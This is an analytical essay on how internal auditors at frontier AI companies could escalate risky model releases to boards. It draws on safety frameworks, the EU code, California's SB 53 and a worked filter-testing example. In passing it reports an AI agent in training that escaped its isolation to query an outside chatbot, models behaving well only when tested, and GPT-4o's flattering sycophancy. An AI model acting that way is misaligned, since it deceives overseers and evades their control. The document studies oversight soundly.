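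OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

The move to staff use matters because the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. Before public release, it runs more safety evaluations and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use. If the evidence is insufficient, it may stop training or hold back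 the release.

An auditor would therefore have at least two decisions to examine for each model, the first of them before any customer has seen the product. The advisory group only "may" check the decisions at each stage, while the board committee oversees them. The news report doesn't describe any rule that the committee must be told about a disputed review.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who assesses a model's risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An internal auditor could find out for the directors by checking who signed the last few assessments.

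### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to release a model. Staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and colleagues and outside experts commented on it. Before releasing a model, the two executives had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its current procedure may differ.

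Under that policy the directors did not have to know what to ask for, but they heard about the decision from the people who had made it. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Internal auditors would do similar work, but they would be there all year and hear about disputes as they arose.

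Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepared a safety case when a model reached one of the framework's capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptably low. Google could make the model generally available only after a suitable governance body judged the case adequate. The bodies the framework listed were internal councils of company staff, and it gave no role to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

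| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules described | 2025 framework, plus the 2026 stage reviews | 2025 policy, since revised | February 2025 framework |
| Who assesses the model | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with comments from colleagues and outsiders | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council |
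| What the board does | Can review and reverse decisions | Hears of the decision before the release | No stated role |

At each company, the people who accept the risk are managers or report to management, as the IIA would expect. The companies differ in how much the directors learn, and only Anthropic's 2025 policy made informing them automatic.

### Which AI companies have internal auditors

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee regular assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The company may outsource the work, though not to the firm that audits its accounts, and a newly listed company has a year to comply. Nasdaq has no such requirement. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected.

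Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Alphabet and Meta, which both trade there, each have one, overseen by the audit committee. Google DeepMind therefore belongs to a group with internal auditors. Neither parent company publishes its audit plan, and outsiders cannot tell whether its auditors have ever examined a decision to release a model. They could do so, since model safety is a risk like any other. But internal audit has traditionally had a strong financial focus, as Schuett points out, and listed American companies have to report on their financial controls every year.

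It is less clear whether the independent developers have internal audit functions. Schuett found none, but he relied on public information from 2024 and allowed that companies might have structures they had not disclosed. A company that plans to sell shares usually builds an audit team beforehand, mainly to test accounting controls, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have hired internal auditors without any of them reviewing a model.

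OpenAI's 2026 governance framework lists the people and bodies responsible for handling these risks, and none of them is an internal auditor. OpenAI checks compliance through "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and an assessment at least once a year, with terms set by the legal department. These are second-line checks, because the lawyers also oversee changes to the framework they are assessing. OpenAI also has outside certificates for its information security, but they don't cover model release decisions.

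*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers across the industry hired outsiders to test particular model capabilities and security controls. However, it found little evidence that anyone was checking governance as a whole or compliance with the safety frameworks. Outside scrutiny has grown since then. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

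### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that internal auditors could catch flaws in a company's model evaluations. He says that some capabilities go untested, that developers grade their own models, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. He adds that tests usually examine only what a model does, not why, so they would miss a model that had learned to behave well only when being tested.

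An auditor could sit in on the discussion of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. Schuett also proposes that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework or treats it as a formality.

Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditor, who is independent of management, without sending confidential information outside the company. This would help with a weakness in Standard 11.5, which only works if the chief audit executive hears about the risk. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical role for internal audit.

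Schuett accepts that audits would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and reported serious ones to the board, which might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can benefit the developer, and notes that Alphabet's shares fell 9%, or about $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A rushed launch can be expensive, but an auditor who examines risk management would not normally check a demonstration for mistakes. The better argument for accepting the delay is that a company cannot undo some of the harm a model does.

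Schuett would rely partly on outside auditors and testers to counter the risk that senior managers capture the internal auditors. AI developers may be especially exposed to this risk, because strong founders run several of them and their staff have little experience of working with auditors.

Schuett also saw few candidates who knew both AI and auditing, so skilled auditors would be hard to find. He recommends both teaching auditors about AI and teaching AI governance specialists to audit. However, a specialist who designed the safety tests last year shouldn't audit them this year.

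Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these limitations. His evidence comes from other industries, where studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may just be more likely to have both internal audit and these strengths, and none of the studies looked at a frontier AI developer. He calls internal audit an obvious first step that might not be sufficient, and he expects regulation will eventually be needed because companies cannot be left to assess themselves.

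### What an auditor could check, and how soon the answer goes stale

Gomez and colleagues address how the function would work in practice, which Schuett left open. They divide the possible audits into three kinds, according to where a catastrophic risk could arise.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | How fast the findings go stale | Cost and delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether filters and refusals hold up | Fast | High |
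| System | Access controls, monitoring, security of the model's files, response to incidents | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, who can override a safeguard, what the board hears | Slowly | Low |

In the example company, a model audit would test whether the filters stop requests for help with breaking into networks. The audit gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but its result can be out of date as soon as somebody finds a new way to word the request. It also needs scarce specialists and can delay the launch.

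A system audit would examine whether the company notices and stops misuse or misbehaviour when the filters fail. An incident at OpenAI shows what such an audit might find. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a top-priority monitoring alert. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The alert may not have been top-priority, or the delay may have had another good reason. An auditor would ask about the delay and report the answer to someone outside the team that handled the incident.

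Gomez and her colleagues put release gates and overrides in the governance category because these are questions of who decides and on what information. An auditor can answer them by interviewing people and reading minutes, without knowing how the filters work. For example, the auditor can find out whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the finding about break-ins, whether the chief executive overruled the group, and whether the directors learned of it. They also think the answers stay valid longer, because companies seldom change who has the authority to decide.

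That last point looks optimistic for AI companies. OpenAI revised its procedures, or announced plans to, in August, September and November 2026, so an audit finished in July would have described rules the company was about to replace. Its findings about how executives treat unwelcome advice would probably have stayed accurate longer than its findings about the rules.

Governance audits can also miss serious dangers. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but left a known weakness unpatched until attackers exploited it. Similarly, an AI company could have every signature on the release form for a model whose filters don't work. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour combining the three kinds of audit, which is the most expensive option.

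Governance audits matter most for the duty to escalate, because they would show an auditor that an executive had accepted a risk. To judge how large the risk is, the auditor also needs evidence from the other two kinds of audit. An auditor who knows only that the chief executive overruled the advisory group has good reason to ask questions, but may not be able to conclude that the risk exceeds the company's limit.

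Timing is another difficulty. The IIA's guidance has auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews for urgent matters, such as a release that went ahead without the required safety approval. A rapid review gives only limited assurance and takes six to eight weeks, during which customers would already have the model.

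A chief audit executive doesn't have to wait for the review, however. Talking to a worried tester and reading the advisory group's recommendation might be enough to reach a conclusion. This is one argument for the staffing that Gomez and colleagues prefer, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists as needed. The specialists would supply technical skills and some independence, and the company could keep its most sensitive material with its own auditors. An entirely outsourced team could start sooner and might look more independent, but would be less likely to hear about a dispute in the week before a launch.

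### What the EU's code and California's law require

Neither the EU's code of practice for AI developers nor California's main AI safety law requires anyone to tell the board that executives have accepted a risk above the company's limit. Both cover how companies should organise their governance, and the EU's code comes closer to requiring an internal auditor.

Developers sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. In Commitment 8, they agree to assign responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The responsibilities they must assign are overseeing how these risks are managed, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the arrangement is adequate. This is close to the three lines model with a board on top. The assurance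 goes to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. The code gives a chief audit executive or a head of internal audit as examples of who might provide it, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent".

A signatory can therefore comply without an internal audit function, since a committee could do the job. Gomez and colleagues note that the code leaves the structure and staffing to the company. The public version of OpenAI's framework names the Irish subsidiary's directors as the overseers but does not identify who gives them assurance, though the longer document it summarizes may.

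Assurance under Commitment 8 also covers whether a process is adequate, not each decision it produces. An assurance provider could correctly tell the directors in January that the company's release reviews were well designed. If the chief executive overrode one in June, the commitment would not require anyone to report it. Elsewhere in the code, signatories agree to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, so the office may read the executives' reasons even if the directors never hear the objections.

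The code could still bring in the duty indirectly. If a company gave the assurance role to a chief audit executive and adopted the IIA's Standards in its audit charter, Standard 11.5 would apply to that person. The assurance role would come from the code, but adopting the Standards would be the company's own choice.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the internal governance practices that ensure it follows the framework. The law does not specify those practices, and it does not require an internal audit function, a board committee, or a report to the directors about a disputed release. If a company promised in its framework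 to tell the board whenever an executive overruled the safety reviewers, breaking that promise would violate the law, but OpenAI's framework contains no such promise.

The law's closest equivalent to escalation is its rule on internal reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

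This channel has one advantage over Standard 11.5, because it doesn't depend on one well-placed person who is willing to be identified. But employees can choose not to use it, whereas the auditor has a duty to speak. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that helped criminals break into a few hundred small companies' networks might not meet that threshold.

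The quarterly schedule is also slow. If a tester reported the problem with the break-ins on 2 April and the model went on sale on 9 April, the company could wait until the end of June to tell the directors.

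## When would a model released over safety concerns exceed the company's limit?

Standard 11.5 applies only when a risk exceeds the company's risk appetite or risk tolerance, so an auditor at an AI company first has to find that limit, usually in the safety framework. The framework works well as a limit when the company skips one of its own safeguards, but less well when safety staff think the rules themselves have missed something.

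### How a safety framework sets a limit

Suppose the framework of the AI company in the example says that if a model can give an unskilled person real help in breaking into computer networks, the company will not release it until skilled testers have tried and failed to get round the model's filters. The first part of this rule is a capability threshold, which describes something a model can do that makes it more dangerous. The second part is the safeguard the company requires once a model crosses that threshold.

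Under this rule, a model that cannot give such help may go on sale without special filters, and a model that can may go on sale if the filters hold. The company has ruled out only the capable model with filters that fail. It did so without estimating how many break-ins that model would cause, which nobody could do with much confidence before the release. The glassware shop's manager can count broken parcels and compare them with the 2% limit. An AI company can check beforehand only what the model can do and whether the safeguards work, so its framework sets limits on those. (A company can also attach a number to the filter test, as in the next section.)

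The framework therefore resembles the shop directors' ban on storing unencrypted card details more than their limit on breakages. It still fits the auditors' vocabulary. The IIA's 2024 glossary defines control processes as the policies and activities that keep risks "within the level of an organization's risk tolerance". If the company installed filters to keep the risk of break-ins within its tolerance, a capable model without working filters presumably exceeds it. Standard 11.5 also covers risk appetite, which a framework states fairly plainly when it names risks the company will not take without safeguards. That would answer an executive who objected that the IIA defines tolerance as acceptable variation in performance, which suits a breakage rate better than a ban.

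One remaining weakness is that the limit may not be the board's. In the IIA's scheme the directors set the risk appetite, but executives often write the safety framework. If the directors approved the framework, the auditor can treat it as their limit. If they have only seen it, it is still good evidence of what they accept, since the company published it and they let it stand. At large developers, California's law strengthens the case for treating the framework as the board's limit, since few boards would say they were willing to break a framework that the law requires the company to follow.

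The other weakness is vague wording. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from highly capable models, and it leaves the chief executive to accept whatever risk remains. That acceptance is better read as a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient, which can be wrong. An executive could argue that any risk the chief executive accepts is within the limit by definition, but then OpenAI would have no limit. An auditor who challenges the chief executive's judgement needs stronger grounds than one who finds that the filters are missing.

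### What the EU's code adds

A company that signs the EU's code of practice must set something closer to a proper tolerance. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must write down how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It usually does this with measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

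The company must then apply the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, abilities that improve after the test, and users who get round the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

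This changes what counts as accepting a risk. In the IIA's scheme, managers can accept a risk just by carrying on, but under the code, carrying on without a determination departs from what the company promised. The company's report on each model must also list foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold. If one of those conditions comes true in June and the model is still on sale in July, the auditor has clear grounds to question management.

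The company still writes its own criteria and chooses its own margin, and it can express a risk in words such as "moderate". The code covers only risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market.

### Five disputed releases

These cases all assume that the chief executive has released the model and that the auditor has raised the matter with senior management without resolving it. The 2017 column applies the old Standard 2600, which covered risks that "may be unacceptable".

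| What happened | 2017 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a safeguard that its framework required | Tell the board | Tell the board |
| The company met every rule, but safety staff object | Tell the board if the objection is serious | No duty, unless the objection shows that the company did not really meet a rule, or that the risk exceeds its wider appetite |
| The company loosened its framework shortly before the release | Tell the board, unless the directors approved the change and knew what it was for | Tell the board if the old limit was the directors' and only executives changed it |
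| No rule covers the hazard | Tell the board if the possible harm is serious | Tell the board only if other evidence shows that the directors would refuse the risk |
| The evidence is too weak to tell | Tell the board if the possible harm is serious | No duty, unless the framework requires evidence of safety before release |

The skipped safeguard is the easiest case to judge. The framework requires effective filters, but testers bypassed the ones in place and the company released the model anyway. The auditor doesn't have to estimate how likely an attacker is to do the same, because the company decided in advance that it would not accept this risk.

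Executives may reply that they used other safeguards, such as watching for suspicious accounts and closing them. If the framework allows equivalent safeguards, the auditor has to find out whether these are equivalent. If it doesn't, the executives need the board's permission for an exception, as the shop's manager did for the padded boxes. They could also sell the model only to customers they have vetted, which might bring the risk back within the limit.

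Not every broken rule puts the risk over the limit, however. If the filters worked but an executive signed the test report two days late, the late signature is what the IIA calls a finding, a gap between how things should be and how they are. It belongs in an audit report, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous, and Standard 11.5 concerns levels of risk.

### When the rules are met and safety staff still object

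Suppose the filters passed testing, but three members of the safety team write a memo opposing the release. The auditor's duty depends on their objection. If they object that the testers had only an afternoon and used only known tricks, they are claiming that the company has not met its own rule. The auditor should investigate that claim, and if it is true, the case becomes one of a missing safeguard.

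If the staff accept that the company followed the rule but think the rule is too lax, they disagree with the limit itself. Under the 2024 wording, the auditor then has no duty to go to the board unless the company's wider risk appetite is evidently narrower than its framework. The old wording covered more cases because the auditor did not need to be certain that the directors would find the risk unacceptable. They might well do so if the company's own specialists think a release could lead to serious harm.

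The newer wording has some merit. A large company will nearly always have some employee who opposes a release, and directors who receive every objection will soon stop reading them. The IIA's old guidance dealt with this by limiting the duty to highly significant risks, which would have excluded most complaints but still covered a warning about attacks on computer networks.

The IIA's Standard 8.1 also requires the chief audit executive to give the board the information it needs for oversight, including unrequested information that the executive judges valuable. A signed objection from the safety team would usually qualify. This duty applies at any level of risk, so it covers much of what Standard 11.5 now leaves out. But it depends even more on the auditor's judgement, and a cautious auditor could decide that the objection was not valuable enough to pass on.

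### When the company loosens its framework before a release

A company can bring a model within its limit by changing the limit. That is sometimes reasonable, for instance when a rule requires a test for a weakness that no longer exists. The auditor needs to know who approved the change and what they knew at the time.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the security rules for ASL-3, a stricter class of models, no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

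If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors changed their own limit, and a release within the new limit would not trigger Standard 11.5. An auditor would still want to know whether the company had already met the older, stricter rule, in which case the change made no difference to the release. If it had not, the auditor should check whether the directors knew that a model was waiting. The old Standard 2600 would have covered a change that the directors approved without knowing its purpose, because the risk might still have been unacceptable to them. Under Standard 11.5, the new limit would formally still be theirs, so the auditor would have to rely on the duties to disclose material facts and to give the board useful information.

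OpenAI gives executives more control over the limit. Under the new version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate decides on both releases and changes to the framework, after a review by the Safety Advisory Group. The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

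An auditor can treat those conditions as part of the limit. OpenAI could lower a safeguard and stay within its framework if it met them all. Lowering the safeguard quietly would breach the framework, even if the chief executive had signed the decision.

Suppose the example company's chief executive deletes the filter test from the framework a week before the test would have blocked a launch. If the directors approved the old version, their limit still stands, because an executive cannot raise it for them. The auditor should compare the model with the old rule and go to the board under either wording. If the directors left the whole framework to the executives, deleting the test breaks no limit of theirs, and the auditor has to work out their risk appetite from other evidence. The 2017 wording would have been much easier to apply in that case, because deleting the test so close to the launch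 is good reason to think the directors might object.

The EU's code makes such changes easier to detect. For every update to its framework, a signatory must record what changed and why, with a version number and a date, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. It must also confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, though it is not entirely clear whether a later amendment restarts those two weeks. A framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, which might not include the board's. The code was not yet final when Anthropic and OpenAI made their changes.

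### When no rule covers the hazard, or the evidence is too weak

Safety frameworks focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that encouraged lonely users to stop seeing their friends could do a lot of harm and still fall far below that threshold.

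Without a rule, an auditor under Standard 11.5 has to show that the risk exceeds the company's general risk appetite. It might be enough that the directors approved a policy on protecting vulnerable customers, that they settled a lawsuit over a similar product and promised to do better, or that the company published a description of how its models ought to behave. An auditor who finds nothing of this kind cannot conclude that the company has a limit for the model to exceed. Under the old wording, the auditor only had to judge whether the directors might object, which is often possible without a document.

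A company that has signed the EU's code has less excuse for the gap. The code's examples of risks that signatories must consider include risks to public mental health. If a company identifies one of these risks as systemic but can't define tiers for it, it generally has to write another test of whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor could report a missing test as a finding before any model went on sale, when the discussion would be much calmer than after a launch.

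The wording matters when the evidence is weak. Suppose the testers could not get the model to help with a break-in, but they had little time and suspect that it behaved well because it detected the test. Under the 2017 wording, the auditor could tell the directors that the model might be over the limit and that nobody knew whether it was. Under the 2024 wording, the auditor must first conclude that the risk exceeds the limit, and cannot do so without knowing whether it does.

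The answer can change if the framework puts the burden of proof on the company. Some rules require safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous. A poor test then leaves the model below the threshold, which gives the company a reason to test less thoroughly. Other rules require evidence that the model is safe enough before release. Releasing a model without that evidence is itself a breach, so the auditor has a duty to act even under the stricter wording.

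The EU's code belongs mostly with the second kind. A signatory may proceed only after determining that the risks are acceptable, and its safety margin has to allow for tests that miss things. A company that can't tell whether a risk is acceptable therefore may not proceed. This is probably the most useful thing the code gives an auditor in uncertain cases, but its usefulness depends on the margin. A company that chose a small one could still call a doubtful model acceptable.

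### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the main source here, reports that the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

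OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users. No check before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance. The testers had not named sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

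OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought this was the biggest mistake in the episode. The user trial was a particularly poor guide because people often enjoy being agreed with, so a model that agrees too readily can score better for it. OpenAI thinks a similar bias helped cause the problem, because it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on.

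Even so, an auditor would probably not have had to go to the board before the launch under either wording. No rule in OpenAI's safety framework covered flattery. Ten days before the rollout finished, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the hazards the framework tracked, but that category concerned convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, and might not have covered this fault. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, did discourage sycophancy, but nobody had measured the model against it. A few testers' remarks about tone would hardly have looked like a highly significant risk, even to an auditor applying the old "may be unacceptable" wording.

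The duty would not have arisen after the launch either. Within four days of starting the rollout, management had decided to withdraw the update, so it had not accepted the risk.

An auditor could have done more several months earlier. OpenAI knew of a hazard and had published a rule against it, but its release process had no test for it. An auditor who compared the Model Spec with the list of checks would have found this gap without using the model. If management had then declined to add a test, it would have accepted the risk for every later update. Under the 2017 wording, the auditor could have taken that decision to the board because directors might object to an untested hazard in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Under the 2024 wording, the auditor would first have had to decide whether the Model Spec expressed the directors' limit or only the product team's aims.

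OpenAI also committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to blocking launches over problems such as deception or poor reliability, even when user trials look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. An auditor can check the next release against these commitments, since there should now be a record of who approved the behaviour and what the testers thought. The commitments don't settle how strong the testers' doubts must be to stop a launch.

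The EU's code might not have caught the update even if it had applied. Signatories must go through its risk process before a significant update to an existing model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A company that underestimates an update could skip the assessment that would have corrected its mistake.

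### What if the harm falls on outsiders?

The limits in all these cases are the company's own, but a dangerous model may harm people who have no connection with the company. The IIA's Standards give some weight to such people. One stated purpose of internal auditing is to help organisations serve the public interest, and the IIA's standards board is supposed to maintain the rules for the public's benefit. Standard 4.2 requires auditors to consider the interests of stakeholders other than those they work for when deciding what careful work requires. The guidance on accepted risks also lists harm to stakeholders among the possible consequences of exceeding the limit.

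An auditor therefore need not call a risk small just because the company would not have to pay for the damage. If break-ins would ruin other firms, the auditor should include that in the account of the risk and in the discussion with senior management.

The limit is still the company's, not the public's. The statement about the public interest describes the purpose of internal auditing, and Standard 11.5 does not mention it. Standard 1.3 forbids auditors to take part in activity that is illegal or discreditable, or that may harm "the organization or its employees", but it does not mention customers or other outsiders.

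Safety frameworks are a better answer than the Standards to the objection that a company's risk limits may not cover harm to outsiders. Most corporate limits protect the company's money, reputation or customers. A rule against releasing a model that helps unskilled people attack networks mainly protects strangers. Once a company adopts such a rule, harm to strangers counts in deciding whether the company has exceeded its own limit, so the IIA's rule helps protect them without any change to its text.

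This is limited by what the framework covers and how strict it is. A company willing to put the public at risk can write a loose rule or leave the hazard out, and its directors can approve either. Standard 1.2 helps a little because it requires auditors to report, under the company's procedures, any behaviour they find that conflicts with the organisation's ethical expectations. A developer that claims to work for the benefit of humanity has set itself high expectations. But the company's procedures determine who receives these reports, and a general statement of purpose would be hard to use against a particular release.

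### Can auditors judge the science?

Few internal auditors could tell whether a model had been hiding its abilities during a test. Under Standard 3.1, they may take on only work for which they have or can obtain the necessary skills. If the team lacks the skills its audit plan requires, the chief audit executive must either find people who have them or explain the consequences to senior management and the board.

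For some of the cases, the auditor needs little scientific knowledge. Auditors can check records to find out whether the company ran the filter test, who deleted a rule and when, and whether the directors saw the change. According to Gomez and colleagues, ordinary skills in auditing computer systems also transfer well to checks on access, monitoring and security. Schuett cites research showing that internal audits of information technology can improve security, though he also cites a study that found auditors' technical competence affects the quality of their work.

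Standard 9.5 also allows the auditor to rely on other people's findings if the chief audit executive documents the reasons, and the guidance recommends considering how independent, competent and objective those people are. The chief audit executive remains responsible for the conclusion, so the safety team's word alone is not enough.

Because the safety team belongs to management, its bias, if it has one, will usually favour the launch that its bosses want. An auditor can give the team's warning against a release more weight than its reassurance, because the warning goes against the team's own interest. Some safety researchers oppose nearly every release on principle, so this does not always hold. An auditor who is unsure can hire an outside specialist to read the test results, or ask the engineers who disagree with the warning to explain why.

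The auditor can't settle a question on which the experts still disagree. The 2017 text did not require the auditor to take a side in a scientific dispute, but an auditor who invokes the 2024 text may have to. An auditor who is unwilling to do that can still report the dispute to the directors under Standard 8.1, with both sides' reasons.

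## How would the escalation run for a single release?

Suppose the directors of the AI company in the earlier examples have approved a limit for its filter test. The filter may miss at most 1% of skilled testers' attempts to get help breaking into computer networks. The company, its staff and all its figures are invented.

### Eight misses in 200 attempts

The testers make 200 attempts on a new model and get past the filter in 8 of them. The chief executive releases the model anyway on Wednesday 3 June and promises a fix within 60 days, by 2 August.

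The filter missed eight of 200 attempts, or 4%, which is four times the limit. A sample of 200 can mislead, so the auditor should calculate a 95% interval, the range of true miss rates that could plausibly have produced this result. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a range of about 2.0% to 7.7%. Even the low end is twice the limit. A filter that missed exactly 1% would let through about two attempts in a typical test of this size, and eight or more in only about one test in 1,000. The auditor can safely conclude that the risk exceeds the limit.

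Although a fix is promised for August, the chief executive has accepted, until then, a filter that misses about 4% of expert attempts. The promise makes the auditor's job easier because it puts the acceptance in writing, with a name and a date.

### Three misses in 200 attempts

If only 3 of the 200 attempts had succeeded, the measured rate would be 1.5%, still above the limit. But the interval would run from about 0.5% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be anywhere from half the limit to about four times it. A filter that missed exactly 1% of attempts would let through three or more in about one test in three.

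More testing would settle the question slowly. If the measured rate stayed at 1.5%, the testers would need about 1,500 attempts before the whole interval lay above 1%. Meanwhile, the auditor has to use judgment, considering how the three attempts succeeded. Any user could copy attempts that only reworded a request, but few would copy ones that each took an expert two days. The results for earlier versions of the filter also matter, as does whether the testers thought they had enough time.

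If the company's rule requires evidence that the filter meets the limit, the company doesn't have it. Even a perfect score wouldn't have provided it, because with no misses in 200 attempts the interval would still reach about 1.9%. The testers would need roughly 380 attempts without a miss to bring it down to 1%. An auditor who did this calculation before the launch could have told the directors that the test was too small for the rule.

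The IIA doesn't define how sure an auditor must be to "conclude" that a risk is over the limit. An auditor who thinks a breach is more likely than not could reasonably escalate, since the best single estimate is above 1%. An auditor who can't decide should still give the directors the figures, without calling the release a breach.

### From the release to the board

In the case with eight misses, one of the testers phones the auditor about the result on Thursday 4 June. The IIA expects the board and senior management to support auditors' unrestricted access to the company's records, but an auditor has to know that a record exists before asking for it. Without the call, the auditor might have learned of the result months later. The auditor now gets the test report and the signed release decision, and checks the count of misses.

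On Friday the auditor meets the release owner, the manager responsible for the launch. The owner explains that all eight successes used the same trick, so the problem may be narrower than the 4% miss rate suggests. That could be true, and the auditor should ask the testers. But attackers share tricks, and one that works every time could soon push the real miss rate above 4%. The auditor asks whether the company could sell the model only to customers it has vetted until the fix is ready. The owner instead offers weekly progress reports, which would not stop any attempts.

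On Monday 8 June the auditor meets the chief executive, the head of safety and the company's lawyer. The auditor asks the chief executive to immediately either bring the model within the limit or ask the directors for an exception. The chief executive declines both, because withdrawing the model would break promises to customers, and plans to mention the filter at the next board meeting on 23 July. The auditor tells the meeting that the matter is unresolved and that the directors will hear about it that evening.

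The guide to the Institute of Internal Auditors' old *Standard 2600* left the auditor to judge how quickly to act, based on the issue's nature, urgency and possible consequences. Here, the auditor could have moved faster. It was polite to wait over the weekend to see the chief executive, but the model was on sale the whole time.

### The memo

The IIA's guidance lists what the auditor's records should contain, and the same items make a good memo to the board.

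| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of the risk | The filter missed 8 of 200 expert attempts to get help with network break-ins (4%, plausible range 2.0% to 7.7%) |
| Reason for concern | The board's limit is 1%, and about 40 attempts a day are probably succeeding |
| Management's reason for not acting | Withdrawal would break promises to customers, and a fix is due by 2 August |
| Person who accepted the risk | The chief executive, by name |
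| Dates of the discussions | 5 June with the release owner, 8 June with the chief executive |
| Actions so far | The auditor proposed limiting sales to vetted customers, and management declined |

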